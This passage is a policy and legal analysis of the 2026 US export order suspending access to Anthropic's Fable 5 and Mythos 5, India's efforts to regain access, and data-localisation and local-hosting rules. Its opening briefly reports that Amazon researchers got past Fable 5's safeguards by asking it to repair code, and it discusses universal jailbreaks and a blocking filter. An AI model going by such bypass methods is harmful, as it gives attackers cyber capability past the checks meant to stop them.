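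The two sides disagree about what prompted the order. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report.

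If that comparison is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and a government may reasonably not want to wait for one. That would be a better reason to require repairs than to impose a worldwide ban that included allied governments. Under the order's wording, even Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, needed a licence to continue.

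The department apparently decided alone. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. An ally could have objected beforehand only if it knew about the order, and even other American agencies had no formal part in it.

### Did Mythos 5 return to India?

The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The list had roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. By then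 Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

Accounts of what happened next differ, mostly because they were written a few days apart. Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic would begin restoring global access to both models. A few days later, Gupta (2026) wrote in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* that Fable 5 had returned to India but that only the original Glasswing participants could use Mythos 5.

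| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | The organisations on Lutnick's list, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| 1 July | The public again, including in India | A set of US organisations |
| 13 July | The public | India was still negotiating for access |

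Mythos 5 did not return to India on 1 July. Anthropic probably caused the confusion with a one-line update that day, which described access to both models as "restored". In a longer statement the day before, the company had said more precisely that it had restored Mythos 5 for American organisations and was still coordinating with the government about international partners. CERT-In had access to Claude Mythos by early November.

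"Return" may be the wrong word, because the few Indian organisations that gained access in early June had the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. Nobody has reported that any of them received Mythos 5 in the three days before the ban.

Accounts of the legal position after June conflict. Gupta writes that Washington had retained export restrictions on Mythos 5, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes an announcement in which Lutnick said that neither model needed a licence any longer. After that announcement, an understanding between Anthropic and American officials, rather than the June order, seems to have kept Mythos 5 out of India. Indian officials could not look up the terms of that understanding or learn what would end it.

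### Early access for the American government

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which planned a gentler procedure. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set it up:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of classified tests of cyber capability, which models count as "covered frontier models".
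2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the public release, so the government could have access a month before the first American bank and longer before everyone else. The executive order says agencies should help organisations including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools, but it does not mention allied governments.

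The procedure is formally voluntary, and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. Critics on the left and right nevertheless think it has resulted in licensing. On 26 June, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto involuntary preapproval regime. The same day, OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the restricted release "bad news", and adds that the administration reportedly approved a broad launch by 8 July. Conner (2026) made the same charge of de facto licensing in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, published on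 the legal site Lawfare. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent support.

Licensing normally means a company needs permission to act and faces a penalty for acting without it. The critics' case takes the permission from one event and the penalty from another. OpenAI waited for permission, and it had just seen Anthropic lose two products. Woodward and Rogoyski add that other leading developers have reportedly accepted the government's right to approve customers for their most advanced systems.

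This argument has limits. The order to Anthropic rested on export law, not the voluntary procedure, and came after the models were already on sale. OpenAI could legally have refused the request. Two cases within a month also do not show how the government will treat every later model. Still, a developer that has seen a competitor's product become unavailable on a Friday evening is unlikely to treat the next request as optional, so the critics' description is accurate enough for that developer.

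An affected state might prefer an open licensing law, which would normally have published criteria, a time limit for decisions and court review. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October. Conner says it is still unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If a developer turns down a request from the French or Indian government, officials there may be unable to tell whether the company or the US government made the decision.

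### When two governments give opposite orders

Suppose an Indian law lets CERT-In test any frontier model that could endanger Indian banks, and CERT-In orders a developer in San Francisco to give its testers access within 30 days. If the developer has also received an American letter like the one of 12 June, it would break American law by giving access without a licence and Indian law by refusing.

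The developer can apply for a licence and ask CERT-In for more time. A licence would end the conflict, but officials in Washington have no reason to meet an Indian deadline. The developer can also offer a substitute, such as an older model or technical documents. However, CERT-In would learn little about the new model from an older one, and detailed documents about how the new model works may themselves be controlled technology.

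The developer can also leave the Indian market. Whether this helps depends on how the Indian law is written. If testing is only a condition for selling in India, the developer can obey both governments by not selling there, so its duties never strictly conflicted. It would still lose a large market. According to industry estimates that Gupta cites, India is Anthropic's second-largest market by consumption. In the example, however, CERT-In wants to test the model because attackers might use it against Indian banks. They can do that whether or not the developer has Indian customers, so leaving the market would not satisfy the order.

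A developer that cannot obey both the American and the Indian law will almost certainly break the Indian one. A wilful violation of American export law can bring a fine of up to a million dollars and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. American courts can also reach the company's executives and most of its property. India can only fine a local subsidiary or seize local property.

#### What courts have said

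In an Indian court, the developer would argue that American law left it no choice, a defence known as foreign legal compulsion. Many of the best-known cases on this defence are American, which an Indian judge could consider but would not have to follow.

Venezuela had forbidden oil companies to supply a particular American refiner, and the refiner sued the companies for boycotting it. In 1970 a federal court in Delaware ruled for the companies, holding that the Venezuelan government's compulsion was a complete defense.

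American courts have been less lenient when a company withholds evidence. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company sued the American government to recover property seized during the Second World War, but did not hand over bank records because Swiss law forbade it. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should not have dismissed the case, because the company had tried in good faith to comply, but it let the judge draw conclusions against the company from the missing records. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over evidence did not stop American judges from ordering a French company to do so. In 2019 an appeals court upheld penalties of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that withheld records about North Korean business, even though the banks said Chinese law barred them from handing the records over.

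The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on a conflict closer to the Indian example. An EU law forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions on Iran. Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States, ended its contracts with an Iranian bank. The court held in 2021 that a judge could declare the termination invalid if the company had acted because of the sanctions, but first had to consider whether doing so would cause the company disproportionate losses.

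The letter of 12 June would have given a developer a strong excuse, because the developer could have shown the judge a written order backed by criminal penalties. It would also have needed to show that it had applied for a licence, since the Swiss company's good faith mattered a great deal in 1958.

The excuse would have been much weaker a month later. A developer that withholds a model because American officials asked it to, or because it is still "coordinating" with them, has chosen to do so, even if it had good reason to fear the alternative. The American government's preference for voluntary arrangements therefore makes it harder for developers to defend themselves abroad. A developer that expects a foreign testing order would be better off with a formal refusal from BIS than with an informal request by telephone.

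Even a successful excuse protects the developer only from punishment. CERT-In would still not have tested the model, and the Reserve Bank could still tell Indian banks not to use it.

#### Testing inside the United States

If CERT-In had sent its testers to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, they would have needed the same licence as in New Delhi, because the June letter covered foreign persons wherever they were, as well as deemed exports. Under ordinary export rules, for some kinds of technology, testing on site could remove the need for a licence because nothing would leave the country.

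Sending officials to California would also weaken India's legal position. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of the law, a state should not normally require anyone to do something in another country that is illegal there. India has a good claim to decide what companies may sell in India, but a much weaker claim to decide what an engineer in California must show visiting officials.

The answer changes if American citizens or permanent residents do the testing. CERT-In could write the tests, and an American laboratory or the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could run them and report the results, so no foreign person would use the model. A report that gives only the number of flaws the model found should cause no difficulty. A report with working exploits might, because the government could treat those as controlled technology even if access to the model raised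 no problem.

This arrangement would work well for judging how dangerous a model is, but much less well for finding flaws in India's own payment systems, because the testers would need the code. Sharing it would give a foreign laboratory a detailed view of the systems' weak points, which national security officials would be unlikely to welcome. The arrangement might still be useful for testing widely used commercial products, whose code is less sensitive.

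### The case for withholding and the case for access

The home state's strongest argument is that controlling access helps stop the spread of weapons. A model that finds flaws for a defender will find the same flaws for an attacker. Each additional foreign user adds an account that someone can steal and a person who may try to get around the safeguards. Many governments that want to defend their networks also have agencies that break into other people's, and the home state cannot be sure which agency will use the model. Once someone has copied an exploit, no one can take it back. Only the home state can stop access quickly, so the harm may be permanent if it wrongly releases a model, whereas it can later reverse a decision to withhold one.

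On this view, delaying the spread is enough. Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months of June, and software makers can repair many flaws in that time. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that American controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has published the weights of Mythos 5, but similar abilities are spreading through open-weight models, so the delay may be short.

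The affected state's strongest argument is self-defence. Its banks run much of the same software as American banks, and attackers will sooner or later have a model that can find the flaws. If only American defenders can search for them first, the affected state is exposed however careful it has been. It also has systems that no foreign partner will test for it, such as software written for a single ministry. Giving it access would also benefit other countries. Outlook Business reported in the spring that the Indian software industry's association had asked Anthropic to include Indian firms because their software supports systems worldwide.

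A country without a frontier model still has some defence, because it can repair the familiar weaknesses that AI-run attacks have used so far. India could also do a good part of the testing by other means, but how much is uncertain because two reports of the same speech by IT secretary S. Krishnan differ. In Gupta, he describes the available substitutes as 60 to 70 per cent as capable as Mythos. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports him as saying that existing models could handle 60 to 70 per cent of the testing work.

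The non-proliferation argument is strong against releasing an unprotected model to the public, but considerably weaker against giving a friendly country's cyber agency access to a model on the developer's servers. The weights stay in the data centre, and the developer can limit the number of users, log their queries and end access within minutes. Some risk remains, because an agency can misuse what it learns or have a spy on its staff, but the same is true of the roughly 100 American organisations on Lutnick's list. A licence limited to named testers would protect most of what the home state cares about. The June order made no such distinction, even for close allies. The Biden administration's rule on AI exports, which Trump's administration rescinded in May 2025, had given preferential treatment to 18 close allies, not including India.

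#### How India and Europe responded

Woodward and Rogoyski report that France's president publicly said Europe's governments could not rely on AI models that someone might shut down from one day to the next. He objected more to the ban's speed than to the ban itself, so lifting it after 18 days did not resolve that concern. A hospital that had connected its work to Fable 5 in June would have learned that another government could interrupt that work without warning.

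India sought promises of continued access to AI while preparing to manage without them. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government began working on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure within days of the order. Krishnan was in Washington in late June, and New Delhi then said that the United States had pledged continued access to AI, Seth (2026) reports in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*. Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that cooperates on AI supply chains. Whatever the pledge covered, it did not give India access to Mythos 5. It became public at almost the same time as Lutnick's list, which restored that model only to American organisations.

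Krishnan's ministry then adopted what the Indian press called a fallback. It tested critical code with the models it could get, sped up work on Indian frontier models and encouraged government departments to set aside at least 15 per cent of their IT budgets for cybersecurity. The testing and the cybersecurity spending could help within months. An Indian frontier model would take much longer, and by the time it matched Mythos 5, the leading American models would probably be more capable than that.

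Private companies had a quicker alternative in open-weight models, which they could run on computers in India. Gupta reports that Indian firms were increasingly evaluating such models, including GLM-5.2 and Qwen, both Chinese. Experts told the newspaper that firms which switch are unlikely to return soon, because they would have to repeat their performance tests, staff training and regulatory certification. This complicates the non-proliferation argument, because a customer that moves from Fable 5 to a downloaded model leaves a service whose developer can block attacks and starts using a model that nobody outside the customer's premises can monitor.

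Europe has reacted this way before. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with American control of GPS. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The comparison supports the prediction that allies will look for alternatives, but it does not show that they will succeed with AI, because a navigation satellite remains useful for many years, while a frontier model can fall behind in a few months.

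## Data localisation and local hosting

A government that fears losing a foreign service, or distrusts the country where the service runs, can demand that part of it move inside its own borders. Data localisation is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country. Local hosting means running the model itself on computers there. In the spring of 2026 Indian officials asked Anthropic for local hosting, and by October some of the company's models were running in Mumbai and Hyderabad, though not Mythos, the model that had prompted the request.

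### Five questions about one service

"Hosted in India" can mean several things, because an online AI service raises at least five questions about place and control:

- Where does the customer store its data?
- Where are the computers that run the model, and so perform inference?
- Where do the customer and the operator keep their logs, the records of who asked what and when?
- Who can update the service, read its logs or switch it off?
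- Whose courts can order someone to hand over the data?

A model often runs in a different country from the one where its customers' data is stored. In May 2025 OpenAI began letting Indian customers store their data in India, but its models still ran overseas, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* (2026). Even when customers connect to a model through India, their requests may be processed elsewhere. According to AWS's *Access Anthropic Claude models in India on Amazon Bedrock*, customers could connect to Claude Opus 4.6 in Mumbai or Hyderabad, but the service used "global" routing, which draws on computing capacity around the world. An auditor who saw only "Mumbai" in a bank's settings could easily have concluded, wrongly, that inference was confined to India.

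Business Standard's *From data localisation to AI localisation* (2026) calls local inference one layer of sovereignty. Who administers the server and whose courts have authority over the operator matter at least as much as where the server is, since an engineer in Seattle can administer a server in Mumbai, and a judge in Seattle can give orders to that engineer's employer.

### A payment record goes to Virginia

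A customer in Pune pays a shop 4,000 rupees by phone. Her bank suspects fraud, and an analyst pastes the payment record into a prompt for an American model hosted in Virginia. The record contains her name, her phone number, both account numbers, the amount and the time.

| Stage | Main rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The bank stores the record | Reserve Bank's payment-data rule, 2018 | Storage only in India |
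| The analyst sends it to Virginia | Reserve Bank's clarification, 2019; data protection act, from May 2027 | Allowed for processing a payment, doubtful for later analysis |
| The model runs | No Indian rule on the place of inference as such; American export law | The United States may restrict the service |
| The developer keeps a copy to check for misuse | Reserve Bank's clarification, 2019 | Deletion abroad within a day at most |
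| The bank logs the exchange | CERT-In directions, 2022 | Logs for 180 days, with an unclear duty to keep them in India |
| An American prosecutor wants the copy | CLOUD Act, 2018 | The developer must hand over what it still has |
| The bank saves the answer | Payment-data rule again | Storage only in India if the answer repeats payment details |

#### The Reserve Bank's rule

The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data*, dated 6 April 2018, gave payment companies six months to store "the entire data relating to payment systems operated by them" only in India. The bank issued the rule under the Payment and Settlement Systems Act of 2007. It said it wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to data held by payment companies and their suppliers. Companies may keep a copy abroad of data on the foreign part of an international payment.

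Payment companies then asked whether they could still process payments abroad. The Reserve Bank of India's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) allowed this if they deleted the data abroad and brought it back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever came first. It also confirmed that the rule covers every bank operating in India and the vendors that banks hire for payment services. Sharing the data with a foreign regulator requires the Reserve Bank's approval.

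The analyst asks her question after the payment has gone through, so she is analysing a payment rather than processing one. The Reserve Bank expects companies to use the copy in India for later work such as handling disputed charges. A cautious bank would therefore assume that the permission in this clarification does not cover her question. Even if it does, a developer that keeps questions for 30 days to look for misuse would exceed the limit by at least 29 days.

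The Reserve Bank's list of covered data includes the amount, time and transaction reference, so a payment record would still be covered if the customer's name were removed. An invented record that resembles a real one would be safer, but of little use for deciding whether a particular payment was fraudulent.

In 2021 the Reserve Bank of India barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from signing up new Indian customers because they had not complied with its data localisation rule. It lifted the ban on Mastercard in June 2022. The Reserve Bank could enforce the rule without an American court because it controlled the companies' access to new customers in India.

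#### CERT-In's rule on logs

CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) require companies and government bodies to keep logs of all their computer systems for a rolling 180 days "within the Indian jurisdiction". These organisations must give CERT-In the logs when they report an incident or when the agency orders it. Investigators can then reconstruct an intrusion that began months before anyone noticed.

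CERT-In's own explanations made the location requirement less clear. Answer 35 of its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* says companies may store logs abroad if they can produce them within a reasonable time, but answer 36 says anyone serving users in India must keep logs and records of financial transactions in Indian jurisdiction. In *New and onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations*, the law firm Linklaters thinks it unlikely that the agency meant to weaken the duty. The simplest course for a bank is to keep all these logs and records in India.

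The bank can obey both regulators, although CERT-In wants records kept for 180 days and the Reserve Bank wants foreign copies deleted within one day. It can keep its own log in Mumbai and make sure that the developer's log in Virginia contains no payment details. The developer must agree to this, however, and may be reluctant to delete the question so soon if it is worried about misuse.

#### The data protection act

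India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act covers all personal data but restricts transfers much less. Companies may send data abroad unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country. Under the 2025 rules, the government can also set conditions on making the data available to a foreign state or its agencies. It may also specify data that companies it classes as significant must not send out of India at all. According to India Briefing's *Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Rules 2025 Notified*, the government had not yet specified that data. Bar and Bench's *MeitY notifies final Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* adds that stricter sector rules continue to apply, so banks must still follow the Reserve Bank's.

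India's DPDP Act takes effect in three steps, on 14 November 2025, 14 November 2026 and 14 May 2027 (Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, *Enforcement of the DPDP Act and notification of the DPDP Rules*). The first step set up the Data Protection Board, and the second concerned consent managers, services through which people control who may use their data. The transfer rules belong to the third step (Nagar, *Govt notifies final DPDP Rules*, 2025), so they did not yet bind anyone in December 2026. India's older data rules contain no localisation duty either (Chambers and Partners, *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, 2025).

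#### How the EU and China would treat the same record

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a French bank send a customer's data outside Europe if the data stays protected. The bank may send it to a country whose law the European Commission considers adequate, or sign standard contract terms with the recipient. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for transfers to the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. A new arrangement has been in force since 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025. The bank could probably send the data to Virginia if the AI developer receiving it had joined that arrangement.

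China is stricter than both. Operators of critical information infrastructure, which can include large banks, must store personal data in China and pass a government security assessment before exporting it, unless the transfer is exempt. Other companies need an assessment, a certificate or a standard contract, depending on how many people the data concerns. Since 2024, small transfers of less sensitive data have been exempt. Chinese law also forbids anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval.

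The EU has a milder version of that last rule. A foreign court's order does not justify a transfer unless an international agreement supports it or another lawful ground applies. India's payment-data rule mostly governs where companies keep data. It is stricter than European law on that point but deals much less with foreign courts.

### The payments corporation's testing problem

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which hundreds of millions of people use to pay each other and shops by phone. In April 2026, NPCI wanted to find unknown flaws in UPI before attackers did. Reuters' *India's central bank in talks with global regulators* reported on 22 April that NPCI and a few banks were seeking early access to the AI model Mythos. One source doubted they would get it, because the model ran on strictly controlled servers in the United States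 and testing with local data abroad could be difficult. Other sources expected the Reserve Bank to insist that any analysis of Indian customers' data comply with its data localisation rule.

The payment-data rule was probably a smaller obstacle than this suggests. To find a flaw in UPI, a model has to read the program code and try things out on a test copy, but it doesn't need records of customers' purchases. The data that the Reserve Bank lists doesn't include the code of a payment program, and NPCI could fill a test copy with invented customers. NPCI would have to check old logs and settings files carefully, because real account numbers and passwords tend to end up in them.

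The code was the bigger problem. A successful search of it would produce a list of ways to break into India's main retail payment system, and that list would be on a computer in the United States. Indian law might permit this, but a security official could reasonably refuse. Anthropic also had to let NPCI use the model before any of these questions arose.

By early May, the Indian government wanted Claude models hosted on Indian infrastructure, Outlook Business reported, citing Moneycontrol. Officials argued that AI used in banking, telecoms and critical infrastructure could not run on foreign-hosted systems. Anthropic had given no assurance that it would host the models in India. Separate talks about Project Glasswing continued, so India was seeking both access to one model and local hosting for all Claude models.

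CERT-In's tests with substitute models covered the Aadhaar national identity system and government login systems, according to Outlook Business' *Infosys, TCS join India's Mythos AI risk assessment*.

### What the companies offered

OpenAI had made the first large promise of local hosting before Mythos was public. OpenAI (2026) announced on 18 February that it would become the first customer of a data-centre business run by Tata Consultancy Services. Capacity would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 1 gigawatt, and OpenAI said its most advanced models would run there. A hundred megawatts is about three-quarters of the power that a frontier training cluster of 100,000 chips needs, so this was a serious commitment, though it resolves nothing until the data centre is built.

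Renting computers from Amazon was quicker. On 18 August Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, began offering two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, with an "India Geo" setting. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026) explains that this setting sends inference requests only to computers in the country, for example in Mumbai and Hyderabad. Customers can also have their logs sent to Amazon's storage services, which helps with CERT-In's requirement if they choose an Indian location.

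Anthropic also introduced data residency in India. *Claude AI Gets India Data Residency* (Shinde, 2026) reported the plan on 4 August, and the service was running by 5 October. Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India* lists Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as the models covered. Irina Ghose, who heads Anthropic in India, said regulated customers had asked for data residency and some had paused projects while they waited for it. By September, NPCI, which had sought Mythos in April, was building its own AI platform on Claude, according to Mathrubhumi's *NPCI building AI platform on Claude as India pushes wider enterprise adoption* (2026).

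Officials got the local inference they had asked for on models that anyone can buy, but nothing equivalent for Mythos. CERT-In gained access to Mythos in November through negotiation, not through a localisation rule. OpenAI's case is similar. Four months after the Tata announcement, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) listed the governments that OpenAI said it had partnerships with: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, along with EU institutions. India was not on the list, even though its data-centre deal was far larger than most countries could expect.

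*Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services* (Hindustan Times, 3 December 2026) reported that Anthropic would open a lab in India whose first projects could include government portals. The lab will expand the company's presence in the country and increase the number of public services that depend on an American model.

The table applies the five questions to the new service and to the main alternative, an open-weight model.

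| Question | Claude through Amazon's Indian service | Open-weight model run by an Indian company |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Wherever the bank chooses | Wherever the bank chooses |
| Inference | Mumbai or Hyderabad | The Indian company's computers |
| Logs | The bank can keep its own in India; the operator's depend on the contract | India, if the companies so choose |
| Administration | Amazon, with a model supplied by Anthropic | The Indian company |
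| Disclosure | Indian and American courts | Mainly Indian courts |

Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, points out that Anthropic rents this capacity and does not own the data centres. An Indian order about the service might therefore have to go to Amazon, which runs the computers, while Anthropic still decides which models India gets. The new setting also does not make a bank compliant by itself, a point eWeek's *AWS Adds GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna to Amazon Bedrock in India* makes about the OpenAI models. A bank that sends customer data without a lawful purpose breaks the law whether the data goes to Mumbai or Virginia.

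### Does hosting in India bring authority?

Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos triggers call for sovereign AI infrastructure in India* (2026) lists the government's concerns as national security, data protection, compliance and legal jurisdiction over sensitive information. Local hosting addresses them only if it keeps the data in India, gives Indian courts effective power over the service, ends foreign governments' power over it, and makes the country safer from attack.

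The claim that **the data stays in India** is largely right for the question and the answer. With the Indian setting, the record from Pune never travels to Virginia, so the question of what counts as "processing" does not arise. The claim is weaker for the copy that the operator may keep to detect misuse. The operator of a chatbot for bank customers can keep very little. But if a model writes exploits, its developer has good reason to monitor use closely, and the records it would monitor are the ones describing flaws in UPI. India and the developer therefore disagree most about logs from models that write exploits, the case that started the dispute.

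Local hosting gives Indian courts some additional authority. A judge in Mumbai can order an Indian company to preserve logs, and police can enforce the order the same day. If an intruder used the Indian service to attack a bank, this could save months. But much of that authority does not depend on where the server is. CERT-In already applies its directions to any entity that serves users in India, and requires even a company without an office there to name a contact person.

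A dispute in July 2025 shows that a country's leverage over a foreign provider comes from the provider's business there. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds a large stake, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days, before the court had ruled. Microsoft has a large business in India, which gave it good reason to avoid a court order there and would have done so even if its servers had been in Singapore.

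If police seized a server from a Mumbai data centre, they would probably get encrypted files and no working service. The seizure would also cut off every Indian hospital and bank that used the server.

**Foreign governments lose their hold.** This is mostly wrong as long as an American company runs the service, for two separate reasons.

The first is the CLOUD Act, which requires providers of communication or computing services under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Congress passed it in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to give prosecutors emails stored in Dublin. Prosecutors had demanded the emails in 2013, and an appeals court had sided with Microsoft in 2016. Under the Act, an American judge who is satisfied that there is evidence of a crime can order Amazon to hand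 over a user's question stored in Mumbai.

The company can ask the judge to cancel the order. The act offers a special procedure for this when a foreign customer's data is involved and disclosure might break foreign law, but only if that country has an agreement with the United States. India has no such agreement, unlike Britain and Australia, so for Indian data the company would have to rely on the general principle that courts should respect other countries' laws. American judges weigh that principle case by case and often find it insufficient.

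In June 2025 a senator asked a legal director of Microsoft France, under oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened. Few American prosecutors will care about a 4,000-rupee payment, and the CLOUD Act does not let them search servers in Mumbai at will. Nor can a company hand over a question it has deleted. But a list of flaws in UPI is more sensitive, and American intelligence agencies work under other laws, which protect foreigners less.

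American law can also obstruct Indian investigators. The Stored Communications Act, which the CLOUD Act amended, generally forbids American providers to give the content of communications directly to a foreign government that has no agreement with the United States. If the Act applies to a question that an attacker typed into the Indian service, Indian authorities may order the operator to disclose the question while American law forbids it. The bank's own data is easier to obtain because the bank can hand it over itself.

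The second reason is export control, where local hosting may weaken India's position. It is doubtful whether remote use of a model counts as an export under American law, but running the model in Mumbai means copying its weights there, which is much more clearly an export. American officials would have a stronger legal basis for blocking that transfer than they had for the order of June 2026. That order covered every country, so a copy of Fable 5 in Hyderabad would have had to be shut down too.

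Local hosting does almost nothing to protect a country from attack. A criminal in another country can use the same model through a server in Ohio, or download an open-weight model and run it without a provider. Hosting Mythos in India could help indirectly if it led NPCI to find a flaw it would otherwise have missed. But that benefit would come from access to the model, which NPCI could also get through a server in Virginia if both sides agreed on how to treat the code.

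Local hosting therefore works well for complying with the Reserve Bank's rule but does little to reduce the dependence that worried the IT ministry. The government would gain more protection against American orders by changing who operates the computers than by changing their location.

### The price of another copy

Local hosting adds costs because a company has to buy enough chips for the busiest hour. When Indian offices close, a global service can use the spare chips for customers in Europe and America, while a service confined to India leaves some of them idle. Business Standard notes that combining Mumbai and Hyderabad gives customers more capacity than one city would, but the combined pool is still much smaller than the world's. The problem would be worse for a small country that demanded its own copy of a model, and its customers would probably pay more or get new models later.

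Customers who pay for local hosting get faster answers because the computers are nearby, and regulated firms can start projects that their lawyers had stopped. These benefits were evidently enough to bring OpenAI and Anthropic to a market as large as India, since no law forced them to come.

The more serious objection concerns theft. Every site that runs a closed model holds a copy of its weights and has its own technicians, suppliers and visitors. Stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones. Good encryption and a small staff reduce this risk, and an Indian data centre run by Amazon can be as secure as an American one. But twenty sites are harder to guard than two. If every affected state insisted on hosting the strongest hacking model, the additional copies might lead to the leak they all fear.

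Governments like local hosting because their courts can seize the servers, but developers hesitate because a court could in principle seize the model's weights too. Anthropic accepted that risk for Haiku 4.5, a small model it sells to anyone. Seizure of Mythos's weights could do much more harm, both to Anthropic and to everyone who runs unpatched software.

India's most advanced data centres also rely on foreign chips and networking equipment, which TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* describes as the hardest gap in the country's plans. Even if a model's home state could no longer switch it off in Hyderabad, that state might still refuse to sell India the next generation of chips to run it on.

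### What trade agreements allow

A law requiring foreign AI companies to run their models in India could also break trade rules. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, countries promise to open particular services to foreign suppliers, including those working from abroad. In 2005, WTO judges held that American bans on remote gambling amounted to a quota of zero on a service the United States had promised to open. A local-hosting law would similarly restrict a company that wants to serve Indian customers from Virginia. Whether it breaks a promise depends on what India has listed for that service, and countries drew up most of these lists in the 1990s, without AI in mind.

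India would have several defences. The agreement allows measures needed to protect privacy, and it gives countries wide freedom to protect their essential security in certain circumstances. A separate clause permits financial regulation for prudential reasons, such as protecting depositors or the stability of the financial system. The Reserve Bank's payment rule fits that clause reasonably well, but a rule for all AI services would fit it badly because it would also cover services that pose no risk to depositors, such as a chatbot that writes advertisements.

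Newer agreements go further. The one between the United States, Canada and Mexico forbids governments to require financial firms to use local computers, as long as regulators have immediate, direct, complete and ongoing access to the data. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, also bans most local-hosting requirements, but it allows exceptions for public policy and does not cover financial institutions. India belongs to neither agreement, so the constraints on it are more political than legal. The US Trade Representative has complained about the payment rule in its annual lists of trade barriers for years, and India negotiates with the same government over tariffs, chips and access to Mythos. The WTO could do little to enforce a ruling anyway, because its appeal court has lacked judges since 2019 and a losing government can block a case by appealing to it.

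The North American text contains the best argument against the Reserve Bank's rule, which is that the law can require access for supervisors and let the company choose where to store the data. CERT-In's answer 35 takes this approach to logs. Defenders of localisation reply that governments most need access during a war, a round of sanctions or a bitter lawsuit, when a foreign company may be unable to provide it or its home state may forbid it to. Records stored in Mumbai would still be there. This reply is convincing for payment data, because the records are useful on their own. It is weaker for a model, which needs updates, chips and an operator's cooperation to remain useful.

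Defenders also answer the CLOUD Act by proposing that a domestic company run the service. In France, Thales operates a cloud based on Google's technology, and Orange and Capgemini operate one based on Microsoft's. The French security certificate for such clouds limits foreign ownership, so that American courts have no obvious company to give orders to. An Indian version could put a licensed copy of Claude on computers that an Indian firm administers, with encryption keys that Amazon and Anthropic do not hold. The copy would keep working for a while if the United States stopped the updates. Anthropic would have to trust that firm with the model's weights and lose most of its ability to see how people used the model, and the United States would have to allow the export. Anthropic and the United States seem more likely to agree to this for Sonnet 5 than for Mythos.

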